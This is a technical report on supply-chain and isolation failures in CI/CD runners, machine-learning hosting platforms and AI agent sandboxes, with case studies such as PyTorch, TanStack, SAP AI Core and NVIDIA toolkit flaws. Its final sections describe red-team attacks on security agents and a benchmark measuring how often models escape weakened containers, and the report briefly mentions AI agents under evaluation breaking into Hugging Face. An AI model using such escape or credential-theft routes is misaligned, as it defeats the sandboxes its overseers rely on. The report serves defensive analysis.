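| Build and test | The runner installs packages and runs the code | Any of this code can search for the keys |
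| Publication | A step uploads the finished package or image | Altered software can go out under the project's name |
| Clean-up | The operator destroys the machine or keeps it for the next job | On a reused machine, leftover code can wait for the next job's keys |

GitHub creates a new job token for each workflow run, according to *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2022). The token lets the runner work with the repository, and its default permissions can be permissive or restricted.

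The build and test stage is the most dangerous. Installing a package can run a script written by its publisher, and the steps of a job normally share one machine. A package installed for testing may therefore be able to steal a key intended for the publishing step. A job that builds images may also have access to the Docker socket, which gives it control of the host.

### Changes proposed by strangers

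Anyone can copy a public repository, change the copy and ask the maintainers to accept the change through a pull request. Projects often test pull requests automatically, which means running a stranger's code before anyone has read it.

GitHub's ordinary trigger for this, `pull_request`, withholds the repository's secrets from code that comes from a fork. By default, a first-time contributor's job also waits for a maintainer's approval. A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, gives the job the repository's rights, including access to secrets, and doesn't wait for approval. It suits jobs that label or comment on a pull request, because they don't need to run the proposed code.

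If the workflow then downloads and builds that code, a stranger's program runs with the project's rights. GitHub had warned about this trigger for years, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. Under the five-cause scheme, this is a misconfiguration because GitHub's software runs the workflow as written.

### Reused runners and the PyTorch research

GitHub's hosted runners start each job on a fresh virtual machine, which is discarded when the job ends. An organisation can also attach its own machines, called self-hosted runners, perhaps because it needs special hardware. By default, a self-hosted runner stays in service after a job finishes, so a program left behind by one job can still be there when the next one starts.

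In 2023, security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan used this weakness against PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* explains that an outsider could become a contributor through one pull request and then run any workflow on the project's runners. Stawinski and Khan became contributors by fixing a typo. Their next pull request ran on PyTorch's machines without approval, and they kept control of those machines after the job ended.

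They then took a token with write access from a later job and used it to obtain more powerful keys. These keys gave them access to more than 90 repositories and let them upload files to the Amazon storage that held PyTorch releases. Praetorian, Stawinski's employer, says they could also have added code to PyTorch's main branch, though they didn't try. They changed the title of one release as proof and reported the problem to Meta in August 2023.

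The job already ran on the machine the researchers wanted, so they didn't need to escape from a container or virtual machine. Isolation failed between one job and the next. Two insecure defaults contributed to this failure. Only first-time contributors needed approval, and the runner persisted after its job ended.

Hosted runners depend on GitHub's own security. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes a similar misconfiguration at GitHub. Khan thinks it very likely that he could have put malicious code into the images GitHub uses to start every hosted runner, so that even a fresh machine would have been compromised from the start. GitHub paid him $20,000 for the report. Praetorian counts dozens of such reports and more than $250,000 in rewards across the whole campaign, which suggests that the problem was widespread among large projects but doesn't show how often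 criminals exploited it.

### Codecov

Codecov measures how much of the code a program's tests cover. Customers' build jobs downloaded and ran a Codecov script, the Bash Uploader, to send in the results. In early 2021 an intruder altered the script so that it also collected the job's environment variables, where many teams keep their keys.

The intruder got in with a storage key left in an intermediate layer of a public Docker image, according to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021). Deleting a file in a later layer of an image doesn't remove it from an earlier one. The key gave the intruder permission to change the script in Codecov's cloud storage.

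The alterations began on 31 January and continued at intervals until 1 April, when a customer noticed that the downloaded script didn't match its published checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Duo reports that the customer's message prompted Codecov's investigation. The intruder could have taken any credential that passed through an affected runner, and CNCF TAG Security's *Compromise of Codecov Bash Uploader tool* adds that the intruder could also have accessed the services those credentials opened.

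More than 29,000 organisations used Codecov's tools, according to *Codecov bash uploader security issue*, an account by one of them. That figure counts possible victims, not confirmed thefts. According to the same account, that organisation's team lost nothing because it had limited which jobs received secrets. The altered script had access to secrets without escaping isolation, because customers ran it themselves in jobs that already held those secrets.

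### tj-actions/changed-files

The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a proposed change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it when an intruder turned it into a tool for stealing secrets in March 2025, according to Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*. The intruder reached it through a chain of other projects:

1. In late November 2024 a maintainer of SpotBugs, a bug-finding tool, added a personal access token to a workflow to get around a technical problem. Such a token acts for its owner's GitHub account and can last for months.
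2. On 6 December the intruder stole the token with a malicious pull request, because the workflow used `pull_request_target`.
3. The intruder moved from SpotBugs to reviewdog, a project that publishes code-checking actions. On 11 March one of these actions carried malicious code for a little under two hours.
4. A tj-actions workflow ran the reviewdog code and leaked a token that could change tj-actions/changed-files.
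5. By 14 March the intruder had redirected nearly every version label of changed-files to malicious code, which printed each job's secrets in its log.

SecurityWeek is the source for the first two steps. Early accounts suggested that the intruder may have entered reviewdog through its automatic invitations, but Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) later reported that somebody had taken over an existing member's account.

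SecurityWeek reports that about 160,000 projects used the action directly or indirectly, but only 218 repositories exposed secrets. Gil and colleagues found that the intruder first targeted an open-source project of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, but couldn't use the secrets obtained there.

The malicious code read the secrets from the memory of the runner's software, which ran on the same machine as the job. The published accounts describe no escape from a container or virtual machine. The causes were a misconfigured workflow and a series of exposed credentials.

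CISA nevertheless lists the compromised tj-actions and reviewdog actions under separate CVE numbers and added both to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. Anyone counting incidents who treats every CVE number as a software flaw could therefore record this attack as exploitation, although nobody exploited a programming mistake in either action.

### Shai-Hulud and TanStack

The Shai-Hulud worm, whose first wave Snyk dates to September 2025, automated this kind of theft. If any of the credentials it steals can publish to npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, it uses them to infect more packages there. The worm runs with the same permissions as the command that installs an infected package, so it can steal credentials without escaping from a container.

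In May 2026 a version of the worm spread through TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript libraries. TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack to a workflow that measured how much a proposed change would increase a library's size. The workflow used `pull_request_target` and built the proposed code. On 11 May the attacker opened a pull request, and the workflow ran the attacker's program without requiring approval.

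The program targeted the cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages so that later jobs can start faster. It left altered files there under the name that TanStack's release workflow would look for. The attacker then removed the visible changes from the pull request and closed it, but the cache entry remained.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code, this time in a job with permission to publish. The code took a temporary identity token from the memory of the runner's software and used it to send packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

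Within six minutes, the attacker had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) lists what the malicious versions tried to steal from each machine that installed them, including cloud credentials from metadata services, Kubernetes tokens and SSH keys.

The workflow's author foresaw part of the danger and tried to give read-only permissions to the job that built outside code. But the runner saves the cache with a separate internal credential, which those permissions don't restrict. Using a fresh machine for each job wouldn't have helped either, because the cache carried the attacker's files from one machine to the next.

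TanStack says the attack chained three vulnerabilities, each necessary. By the definitions used here, the workflow was a misconfiguration and the stolen token an exposed credential. The shared cache is closest to an insecure default, since it worked as GitHub had designed it and projects had to take their own precautions. The attack was an isolation failure because code from a stranger's pull request obtained the project's publishing identity, although TanStack doesn't describe an escape from a container or virtual machine.

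An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first malicious version appeared. TanStack had no alerts of its own, and it considers itself lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, which made the attack easier to notice. Some malicious versions stayed available for hours because the npm registry doesn't let publishers withdraw a package that others depend on, so npm's staff had to remove them.

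### Grafana Labs and a missed credential

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among those that installed a malicious version. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records that the code first ran on the company's self-hosted runners at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the first malicious packages appeared. The company replaced the leaked credentials but missed one.

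Three days later an intruder used that credential to start copying all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom not to publish them. Grafana Labs refused to pay. It found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems, and Mandiant, which it hired to check, found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users. Grafana Labs doesn't mention an escape from a runner, and the intruder would have gained little from one because the credential worked from outside the runner.

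### How workflows set their permissions

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it examined don't declare any permissions for the job token. The token then gets the repository's default permissions, which can be restricted. The paper's claim that GitHub gives these tokens full write access therefore overstates the risk.

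More than half of the workflows didn't follow the same three recommendations: they declared no permissions, set no time limit and didn't pin the version of the runner's system. Serious security violations were rare. According to the study, permissive defaults may be a common cause of the omissions.

A scan for missing permissions finds only some vulnerable jobs. It would probably have passed the TanStack job, whose author had set read-only permissions. To find the weakness, a reviewer would have had to notice that the job ran untrusted code and shared a cache with the release workflow.

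### Which remedies would have stopped these attacks

The table gives a judgement for each case, based on the published accounts. Nobody has rerun the attacks with the remedies in place.

| Remedy | Codecov | PyTorch | tj-actions | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived identity tokens | Probably | Partly | Probably | No |
| Actions pinned to a fixed version | No | No | For many users of the action | No |
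| Read-only job tokens | No | Partly | No | No |
| Egress limits | Probably, for customers | No | No | Some thefts, but not the publishing |
| A fresh machine for each job | No | Yes | No | No |
| No outside code with the repository's rights | No | No | Yes, at SpotBugs | Yes |

A project that uses short-lived identity tokens doesn't store a permanent publishing key. The build service verifies a particular job's identity, and npm or a cloud provider gives that job temporary access. A stolen token soon stops working. Attackers stole the SpotBugs token three months before the attack on reviewdog, and the credential that Grafana Labs missed still worked after three days. If both had expired within an hour, the intruders would have had to act immediately.

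But TanStack already used such tokens, and the attacker used one while its job was still running. TanStack points out that any code in an approved workflow could get a token with publishing rights, and that nobody reviewed individual releases. It is considering reviewing releases manually or checking that each one comes from the expected step. Short-lived tokens leave fewer permanent keys for the Shai-Hulud worm to collect, but they don't protect a job that can publish while the worm is running in it.

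A workflow can refer to an action by a version label, which the action's owner can move, or be pinned to the identifier of one exact version. Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066* lists the labels from v1 to v45.0.7 as redirected, so a workflow pinned to an earlier exact version of changed-files would have kept running the clean code. But pinning an action doesn't pin whatever that action calls. Several reviewdog actions called the compromised reviewdog action by label, and OSV's *GHSA-qmg3-hpqr-gqvc* (2025) warns that they were compromised "regardless of version or pinning method". Codecov's customers needed to check the script they downloaded on each run, as the customer who found the alteration did.

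Read-only permissions would have helped most at PyTorch, where the researchers used a job token with write access to reach stronger keys. But some jobs need to write, and every step in such a job normally gets the same permissions. *Granite* (2025) describes a tool that enforces permissions for each step, so a job could publish without letting its test step write. In the tj-actions attack, the important tokens belonged to people or automated accounts, so restricting the job token would not have changed what those tokens could do.

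Egress limits work when stolen data has to go to a destination the build doesn't need. An allow-list would probably have stopped the altered Codecov script from sending keys to an unknown server. It would also have blocked the messaging network that the TanStack malware used to send out credentials. But the tj-actions code put secrets in GitHub's own logs, and the TanStack attacker published through npm, which a release job has to reach.

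GitHub has since blocked this attack through the cache for every project. From 26 June 2026, jobs started by `pull_request_target` and similar triggers can read the main branch's cache but not change it, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* (2026). Trusted jobs can still write to the cache, so a malicious package that gets into one could plant files for a later release.

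TanStack removed `pull_request_target` from its build system and turned off the package caches. The Register's *TanStack weighs invitation-only pull requests after supply chain attack* reports that TanStack was also considering accepting changes only from people it had invited. That would keep out most attackers unknown to the project, but it would also turn away useful contributors. Its effectiveness would also depend on how a project chooses whom to invite, since at PyTorch fixing a typo was enough to become a contributor.

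## Machine-learning platforms that run customers' models

A company that hosts machine-learning models has to accept code from people it doesn't trust, because running customers' code is the service it sells. Customers upload a model, and the platform runs it on machines with graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs are expensive, so platforms often share them among many customers. An isolation failure can then let one customer reach another's models, data or keys.

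### How a model can contain a program

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, but the file that stores them may also contain code. Python's pickle format saves data as instructions for rebuilding it, and whoever makes the file can add an instruction that runs any program when someone loads the model.

Hugging Face, which maintains a large public library of models and also runs them, promotes a safer format called Safetensors, which stores only the weights and a description of their layout. It scans pickle files and labels the dangerous ones, but when Wiz tested the service in 2024, the service still ran a model that the scanner had flagged. Hugging Face considered banning pickle but decided to keep it for now because so many people use it. It says it has strengthened the isolation of the machines that run models.

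A safer format doesn't protect against flaws in the program that reads it. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482), a flaw in the model-loading code of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. An outsider who could connect to the server could use the flaw to read keys and other users' conversations from memory. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the fix came out ten weeks before the disclosure.

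Many platforms also accept code directly. Replicate runs containers that customers package with a tool called Cog, Hugging Face builds applications from customers' Dockerfiles, and SAP AI Core runs customers' training jobs. Hosted notebooks, which are web pages for writing and running code, let every user run commands. A hostile customer of such a platform already has initial access, so the platform's security depends on the controls around the customer's container.

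### What customers share

| Shared part | Purpose | What a hostile customer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes cluster | Places customers' containers on machines | Other customers' pods and stored keys |
| Image registry | Stores packaged applications | The power to read or replace other customers' images |
| Queue | Carries requests to models and results back | Other customers' prompts and results |
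| Cache or file store | Keeps models, packages and training data close to the machines that use them | Private data, or a way to plant files for later jobs |
| GPU driver and its tools | Give containers the use of a GPU | Control of the host |

A platform can block customers' access to these parts or give each customer their own. Separate clusters and machines cost more, especially when a customer uses a GPU for only a few minutes a day.

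### Hugging Face

Wiz's researchers copied the language model GPT-2, altered it to run their code when loaded, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model. It answered questions normally but ran commands when a message contained a secret keyword.

The researchers' code ran in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, where it could query the metadata service and obtain the identity of the underlying machine. To exchange this identity for a Kubernetes token, they needed the cluster's name, which they couldn't guess. The same identity had permission, by default, to list the company's cloud machines, and a label on those machines contained the name. With the token, they listed the cluster's pods and read stored secrets, which could have led to other customers' data.

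Wiz's detailed account describes an isolation failure without a container escape, although its summary mentions "container escape techniques". The researchers obtained an identity meant for the host but didn't take control of the host. Wiz describes the weakness they used as a common misconfiguration or insecure default, and recommended IMDSv2 with a hop limit that prevents pods from reaching the metadata service.

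The researchers found a second weakness in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications. Finished applications ran in a well-restricted environment, so the researchers put their code in the build stage instead. From there they could connect to an internal image registry that also served other customers and overwrite any image in it. The cause was a misconfiguration that gave each build far more access to the registry than it needed. Hugging Face says it has resolved all the issues from this research. The research took place well before July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation broke into the company.

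### SAP AI Core

Wiz's *SAPwned* describes a longer chain of weaknesses at SAP, the German business software company. The researchers signed up as ordinary customers and ran a training job. SAP had some protection against hostile jobs. Its cluster rejected pods that asked to run as root, and a proxy in each pod blocked connections to the internal network.

But the cluster let a pod choose any other user ID, including the proxy's. The network rules didn't apply to the proxy's own traffic, so a pod with that ID could connect to anything. The pod could also share the proxy's process namespace and read a token that revealed the internal network's layout.

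| What the researchers reached next | Opening | Cause under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The internal network | The cluster accepted the proxy's user ID | Misconfiguration |
| Logs from customers' pods | A logging server displayed its own AWS keys | Exposed credential |
| Customers' code and training data | Six file shares required no login | Insecure default |
| SAP's image registry and package store | Tiller, an installation service, gave out their passwords without a login | Insecure default and exposed credentials |
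| The whole cluster | Tiller installed a package that started a pod with administrator rights | Insecure default |

With cluster administrator access, the researchers could read customers' plain-text keys for AWS and other outside services. A customer could therefore have lost data that it had never stored with SAP AI Core.

Wiz calls all of these openings "bugs", though in most cases the software was doing what its settings allowed. It considers the network restriction the main obstacle, because the services behind it gave access to anyone who got past it. Requiring a login on each service could have reduced the takeover to a minor incident.

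Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024. SAP applied a first fix and replaced the exposed keys on 16 February, but the researchers bypassed the fix 12 days later using two new weaknesses. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. According to Wiz, no customer data was compromised.

### Replicate

Wiz also used a malicious Cog container to run code on Replicate's infrastructure. The attack could have exposed all Replicate customers' prompts and results, according to a news report reproduced by Vulners, a database of software flaws. Cyber Security News attributes the problem to weak separation between customers and reports that Replicate fixed it promptly. That description fits a misconfiguration better than a flaw in the container software, but it doesn't prove that a misconfiguration was the cause.

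Wiz gained access to other customers' requests on Replicate a second time, and this time the cause is clear. The researchers used a flaw in the NVIDIA software that lets containers use GPUs.

### Flaws in the GPU layer

A program uses an NVIDIA GPU through a driver in the host's kernel and library files that must match the driver's version. A container image can't include the right files for every host, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes the host's copies available inside each container as it starts. Like runc, the toolkit uses the host's privileges to work on files that the customer supplied.

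In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) explain the first of two serious flaws, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked where each file would go before it attached any of them, but attaching one file could change where a later path led, so the earlier check no longer held. A customer could therefore build an image that made the toolkit attach the host's entire file system to the container.

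The two Wiz researchers tried this on two hosting companies while the flaw was still a zero-day. On a Replicate host they found the password to a central database that queued all customers' requests. Anyone with it could read other people's prompts and change the answers they received. On DigitalOcean's Paperspace they found credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

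On both platforms, the researchers used the flaw to escape the container, then used a credential on the host to reach other customers. A patch would have prevented the escape. Even without one, giving each host credentials for only its own customers would have limited the damage. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, affected a helper program that the toolkit ran as root on the host during start-up. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, this program received environment variables from the customer's image. Some variables make a Linux program load extra code, so an image could use them to run the customer's code as root on the host. Wiz reported the flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin about two months later. Operators who couldn't update could switch off the helper.

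Under the five-cause scheme, this was a software flaw, because the mistake was in NVIDIA's code and an operator with sound settings would still have been vulnerable. Wiz attributes it to "a subtle misconfiguration in how the toolkit handles OCI hooks" (the helper programs), but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes it as a vulnerability in the toolkit.

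These are the clearest cases of a software flaw breaking isolation between customers of a model host, but both came from researchers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none", but CISA made it three days after NVIDIA's bulletin, too early to show whether criminals later used the flaw.

A hosting company's business depends on accepting images from all customers, so it can't avoid the risk by accepting only those from careful ones. Wiz recommends adding a stronger boundary, such as a virtual machine.

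### Ray and the dispute over authentication

Ray is an open-source program that spreads computing jobs over many machines, and companies use it to train and run AI models. It runs whatever code a client submits. Ray's *Security* page warns that anybody who can connect to its management ports can run code on the cluster, and that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". Ray also doesn't separate jobs within a cluster, so two customers in the same cluster have no boundary between them.

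The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported three problems in Ray, including a lack of client authentication, which became CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed the other two but argued that the missing authentication was neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why Ray lacked authentication. Ray exists to run its users' code, so Anyscale reasoned that anyone who can send it a request already has permission to run code, and that the security boundary is the network around the cluster. Anyscale also worried that a login would give operators false confidence and lead them to neglect that network. It still promised to add authentication as an extra layer, because "reasonable minds can differ".

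The argument describes Ray's design accurately, but it depends on operators knowing where the boundary is, and many put Ray on the open internet. A CVE number lets security scanners warn these operators, although for two years there was no fixed version to install. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is labeled "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's objection.

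Ray 2.52.0 added shared-token authentication in 2025 but left it off by default. VulnCheck, which can issue CVE numbers, registered that default as a separate vulnerability on 26 November 2025, but the CVE Program withdrew the number within a week. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that the number "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the earlier one.

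By the definitions used here, both sides are partly right. Ray's missing authentication is an insecure default rather than a software flaw, because Ray works as designed but an operator has to act to make the cluster safe. An operator who opens the port to the internet adds a misconfiguration.

Ray's developers have since moved towards a safer default. Version 2.59 turns authentication on for some single-machine clusters, according to Ray's documentation. According to the development documentation, from version 2.61 the main machine of any cluster won't start without a token unless the operator explicitly turns authentication off. The tokens don't expire, and anyone who can listen to an unencrypted connection can copy one, so Ray's developers still tell operators to restrict network access.

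### The ShadowRay campaigns

Criminals were already exploiting the weakness while its status was in dispute. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported a campaign called ShadowRay, which it traced back to late 2023. Attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers, stolen secrets and installed cryptocurrency miners.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which Oligo found in November 2025 but which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers submitted ordinary jobs to exposed clusters, then used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on every machine. They preferred clusters with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. To avoid notice, they used only about 60% of a cluster's computing power and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring page. They also removed rival groups' miners.

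The attackers stored their malware on the code-sharing site GitLab, which infected machines checked for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, but the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reports that by January 2026 several groups, including established botnets, were exploiting the same weakness.

Lumelsky and Elbaz call the opening a flaw, yet they write that the attackers "didn't need to exploit a vulnerability". MITRE ATT&CK (2024) lists the first campaign under exploitation of a public-facing application, which could distort a count of causes in the same way as the CVE numbers for tj-actions. The entry also lists exploitation to gain higher privileges, so some attackers may have used a real flaw after they got in.

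Oligo counted more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers in 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report. Some are honeypots, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

### Exposed model servers in 2026

A company that runs models on its own machines often uses an inference server, a program that accepts prompts and returns a model's answers. Ollama is one of the most common. It has no built-in authentication, according to *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), and its interface lets clients download, copy and delete models. By default, only programs on the same machine can connect to it, so other machines can reach it only if the operator or whoever prepared the installation changes the setup.

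Estimates of the number of exposed servers range from about 1,000 to 300,000. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack (2026) repeated Cisco Talos's search from seven months earlier and found 22 times as many servers, partly because the search engine had become better at recognising them. Censys's *Ollama Drama* excluded machines offering more than 45 services as likely honeypots. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* mapped exposed servers with Censys's help. Cornelißen (2026) reports the newest count, by the security company Rapid7, in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

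| Source of the count | Date | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| Censys, without suspected honeypots | Apparently September 2025 | About 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | January 2026 | 175,000 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera's estimate | May 2026 | About 300,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

Each organisation searched differently, so the low figure for November doesn't show that operators have closed their servers. The SentinelLABS count covers unique hosts, so it may include machines that were online only briefly. A wider measure from Censys suggests growth, with exposed AI-related infrastructure of all kinds rising by 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*).

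Rapid7 examined the lists of models on the servers it counted and saw signs of outside access on 4,209 servers, or 54.8%. Strangers had left markers on 3,091 servers, sometimes with the server's own address in the marker's name, and 1,817 servers had models downloaded from a bare internet address. Some servers showed both signs. Some of the strangers may only have been testing whether a server was open.

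Criminals use these servers mainly for free computing power. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which looked for open model servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount. Other groups appear to be compiling lists of targets. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) reports that somebody sent bait servers about 27,000 queries asking how many states the United States has, a question that can help identify which model is answering.

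Using an open model server in this way isn't an isolation failure, because the outsider's code hasn't left a container. The danger is greater if the server can act on other systems. SentinelLABS found that nearly half of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model's output trigger programs or data retrieval. But advertising the feature doesn't prove that any tools were connected.

Similar problems affect programs for building AI assistants. The security company Intruder examined a million exposed services and found that many projects leave authentication off by default (The Hacker News, *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services*, 2026). The workflows of more than 90 assistants were open to anyone. Flowise, one program for building assistants, hid its stored passwords, but a visitor could still use the tools connected to them.

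### Researchers' openings and criminals' openings

| | Researchers on hosting platforms | Criminals on exposed services |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An ordinary customer account | An open port on the internet |
| Settings and defaults | Hugging Face, SAP AI Core | Ray, open model servers |
| Software flaws | NVIDIA's toolkit, used on Replicate and DigitalOcean | Not needed to get in |
| Result | Access to other customers' data or keys | Mining, stolen secrets, resold computing power |

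Misconfigurations and insecure defaults appear in both groups, but all the confirmed container escapes through a software flaw come from researchers. Their choice of targets explains part of this difference, since a contest like Pwn2Own rewards finding new flaws, not open ports.

Criminals who want computing power also have less reason to attack a hosting platform from inside. They would need a customer account, which can leave a payment record, and they can use an open Ray cluster without one. Someone who wanted a particular company's private model would have a stronger reason to try. Stealing a model would also be harder to detect than mining, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has done it.

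## How AI agent tools set up their sandboxes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as editing a file, installing a package or running a test. Marchand and colleagues point out that an agent can run code from the start, like a script in the Python service. Safety therefore depends on what the sandbox lets that code reach. Unlike those scripts, an agent often works with its user's own files and accounts.

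The model may misinterpret a task, follow instructions hidden in a web page, or install a malicious package. In each case, the sandbox has to contain the resulting commands.

Some tools relied on user approval instead of a sandbox. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to InfoQ (2026). Most requests may have been harmless, but people who approve nearly everything probably stop reading closely. Anthropic later added a sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%.

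### An audit of twelve security agents

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source agents that search other computer systems for weaknesses. The researchers chose the most popular agents designed to work without inside knowledge of the target. The researchers work for Cracken, which sells a similar product and could benefit if its rivals look unsafe.

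Each tool was tested with its default settings, except that any optional sandbox or safety filter was turned on. The tests also assumed that users had changed default passwords and reset the agent's container after every job. Someone who installs one of these tools and skips those steps would be less safe than the results suggest.

Most of the tools have two main parts: an orchestrator, which communicates with the model and holds the keys, and a worker, which runs the model's commands. The researchers played the owner of a target system who wants to take over the computer of the person running the agent. They left a program on the target that looked useful but had a hidden weakness, and waited for the agent to download and run it.

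This worked in 97.8% of 180 runs, which covered six models and simplified copies of ten of the agents. In the other runs, the model refused to start the security test. Pasquini and colleagues therefore recommend designing these tools as if an attacker already controlled the worker. They then checked what such an attacker could reach.

| Result | Tools, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| No operating-system sandbox | 3 |
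| Some form of access to the host | 10 |
| Ability to run code on the host | 8 or 9 |
| Access to secrets, such as keys for AI services | 11 |
| Control that survives a reset of the worker | 10 |

The paper's text puts the number of tools in the third row at eight, but its results table lists nine. The extra tool is probably PentestGPT, which is missing from the paper's list of routes to the host. The researchers found no reliable route to the host in two tools, Artemis and STRIX, and only STRIX prevented access to its secrets.

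Seven of the tools had filters meant to block dangerous commands or forbidden targets. None of the filters stopped an attacker who could already run code in the worker. They checked the commands the model proposed, but not what the worker did.

### The extra rights and the reasons for them

Pasquini and colleagues list the extra rights that eight of the tools give their containers. In some tools, only the orchestrator's container gets the more dangerous rights.

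| Extra right | Tools, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| NET_ADMIN, for changing network settings | 7 |
| NET_RAW, for forging network packets | 5 |
| Host network namespace | 3 |
| Docker socket | 3 |
| A shared folder of settings or keys | 3 |
| Privileged mode | 2 |
| System-call filter explicitly turned off | 2 |

The researchers explain that security tools often work at a low level of the network or memory. For example, a port scanner may send specially crafted packets to identify a target's operating system. Such tools also need root access inside the container, which all the workers had.

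This explains only some of the grants. The paper describes NET_RAW as unavailable to Docker containers by default, but they normally have it. Scanning a network also doesn't require the Docker socket, which gives control of the host. Pasquini and colleagues think developers often give a tool more access than it needs, sometimes for convenience.

None of the reported routes to the host needed a kernel flaw. PentAGI and DarkMoon shared the Docker socket, and CAI used privileged mode. Sharing the socket was an insecure default in PentAGI, whose example settings file turned it on for anyone who followed the quick-start instructions. PentestAgent shared its settings folder with the container, so an attacker could add a command that the host would run the next time the tool started. AIRecon's container used the host's network, where it could reach an orchestrator that accepted requests without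 a login.

The paper proposes putting each tool that needs special rights in its own container and letting the agent use only a few of the tool's functions. Everything else would run in an ordinary container with no keys, and a proxy outside that container would control its network traffic. A port scanner could then keep its rights without passing them to every command the model writes. The paper doesn't report a test of this design.

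### How ordinary coding agents compare

Ordinary coding agents rarely need to forge packets, so the audit's figures for network capabilities probably don't apply to them. They also tend to encounter fewer hostile systems than agents built to attack strangers' computers. But they may need to build container images, change project files and use online accounts, so the findings about the Docker socket, shared folders and keys are more relevant to them.

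There seems to be no equally broad audit of coding agents from 2026, but narrower reports describe some of the same weaknesses. Pillar Security tested OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI on machines that also ran Docker. The sandboxes restricted the agents' own commands, but a command that reached the Docker engine could make it act outside the sandbox.

Not all the vendors accepted that this was a flaw. One paid for the report but declined to register a CVE number because its sandbox blocks such sockets unless the user explicitly allows them. By that reasoning, the opening is a misconfiguration. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explained the risk.

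According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-20964* (2026), versions of the open-source agent OpenClaw before 2026.2.15 set up their Docker sandbox without rejecting dangerous options such as host networking, shared host folders or a disabled system-call filter. This weakness received a CVE number and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. If a user deliberately chose the same options, that would be a misconfiguration and wouldn't receive a CVE number.

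Isolation can also differ between users of the same tool. Anthropic documents several arrangements for Claude Code, from a sandbox around individual commands to a separate virtual machine, and leaves the choice to users or their organisations. Marchand and colleagues note that large providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while many open-source agents and local tools use ordinary Docker containers.

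### How well AI models use the openings

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), created SandboxEscapeBench, a suite of weakened containers. They told each model to escape its container and read a file on the host, but didn't tell it which weakness the container had. Each model attempted each of the 18 tasks five times. In the first round, an attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

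| Difficulty | Weaknesses | Success of the best models first tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Six dangerous settings, including privileged mode, the Docker socket and a writable host folder | Nearly every attempt |
| 3 | Two dangerous capabilities and five known flaws in runc or the kernel | 40% |
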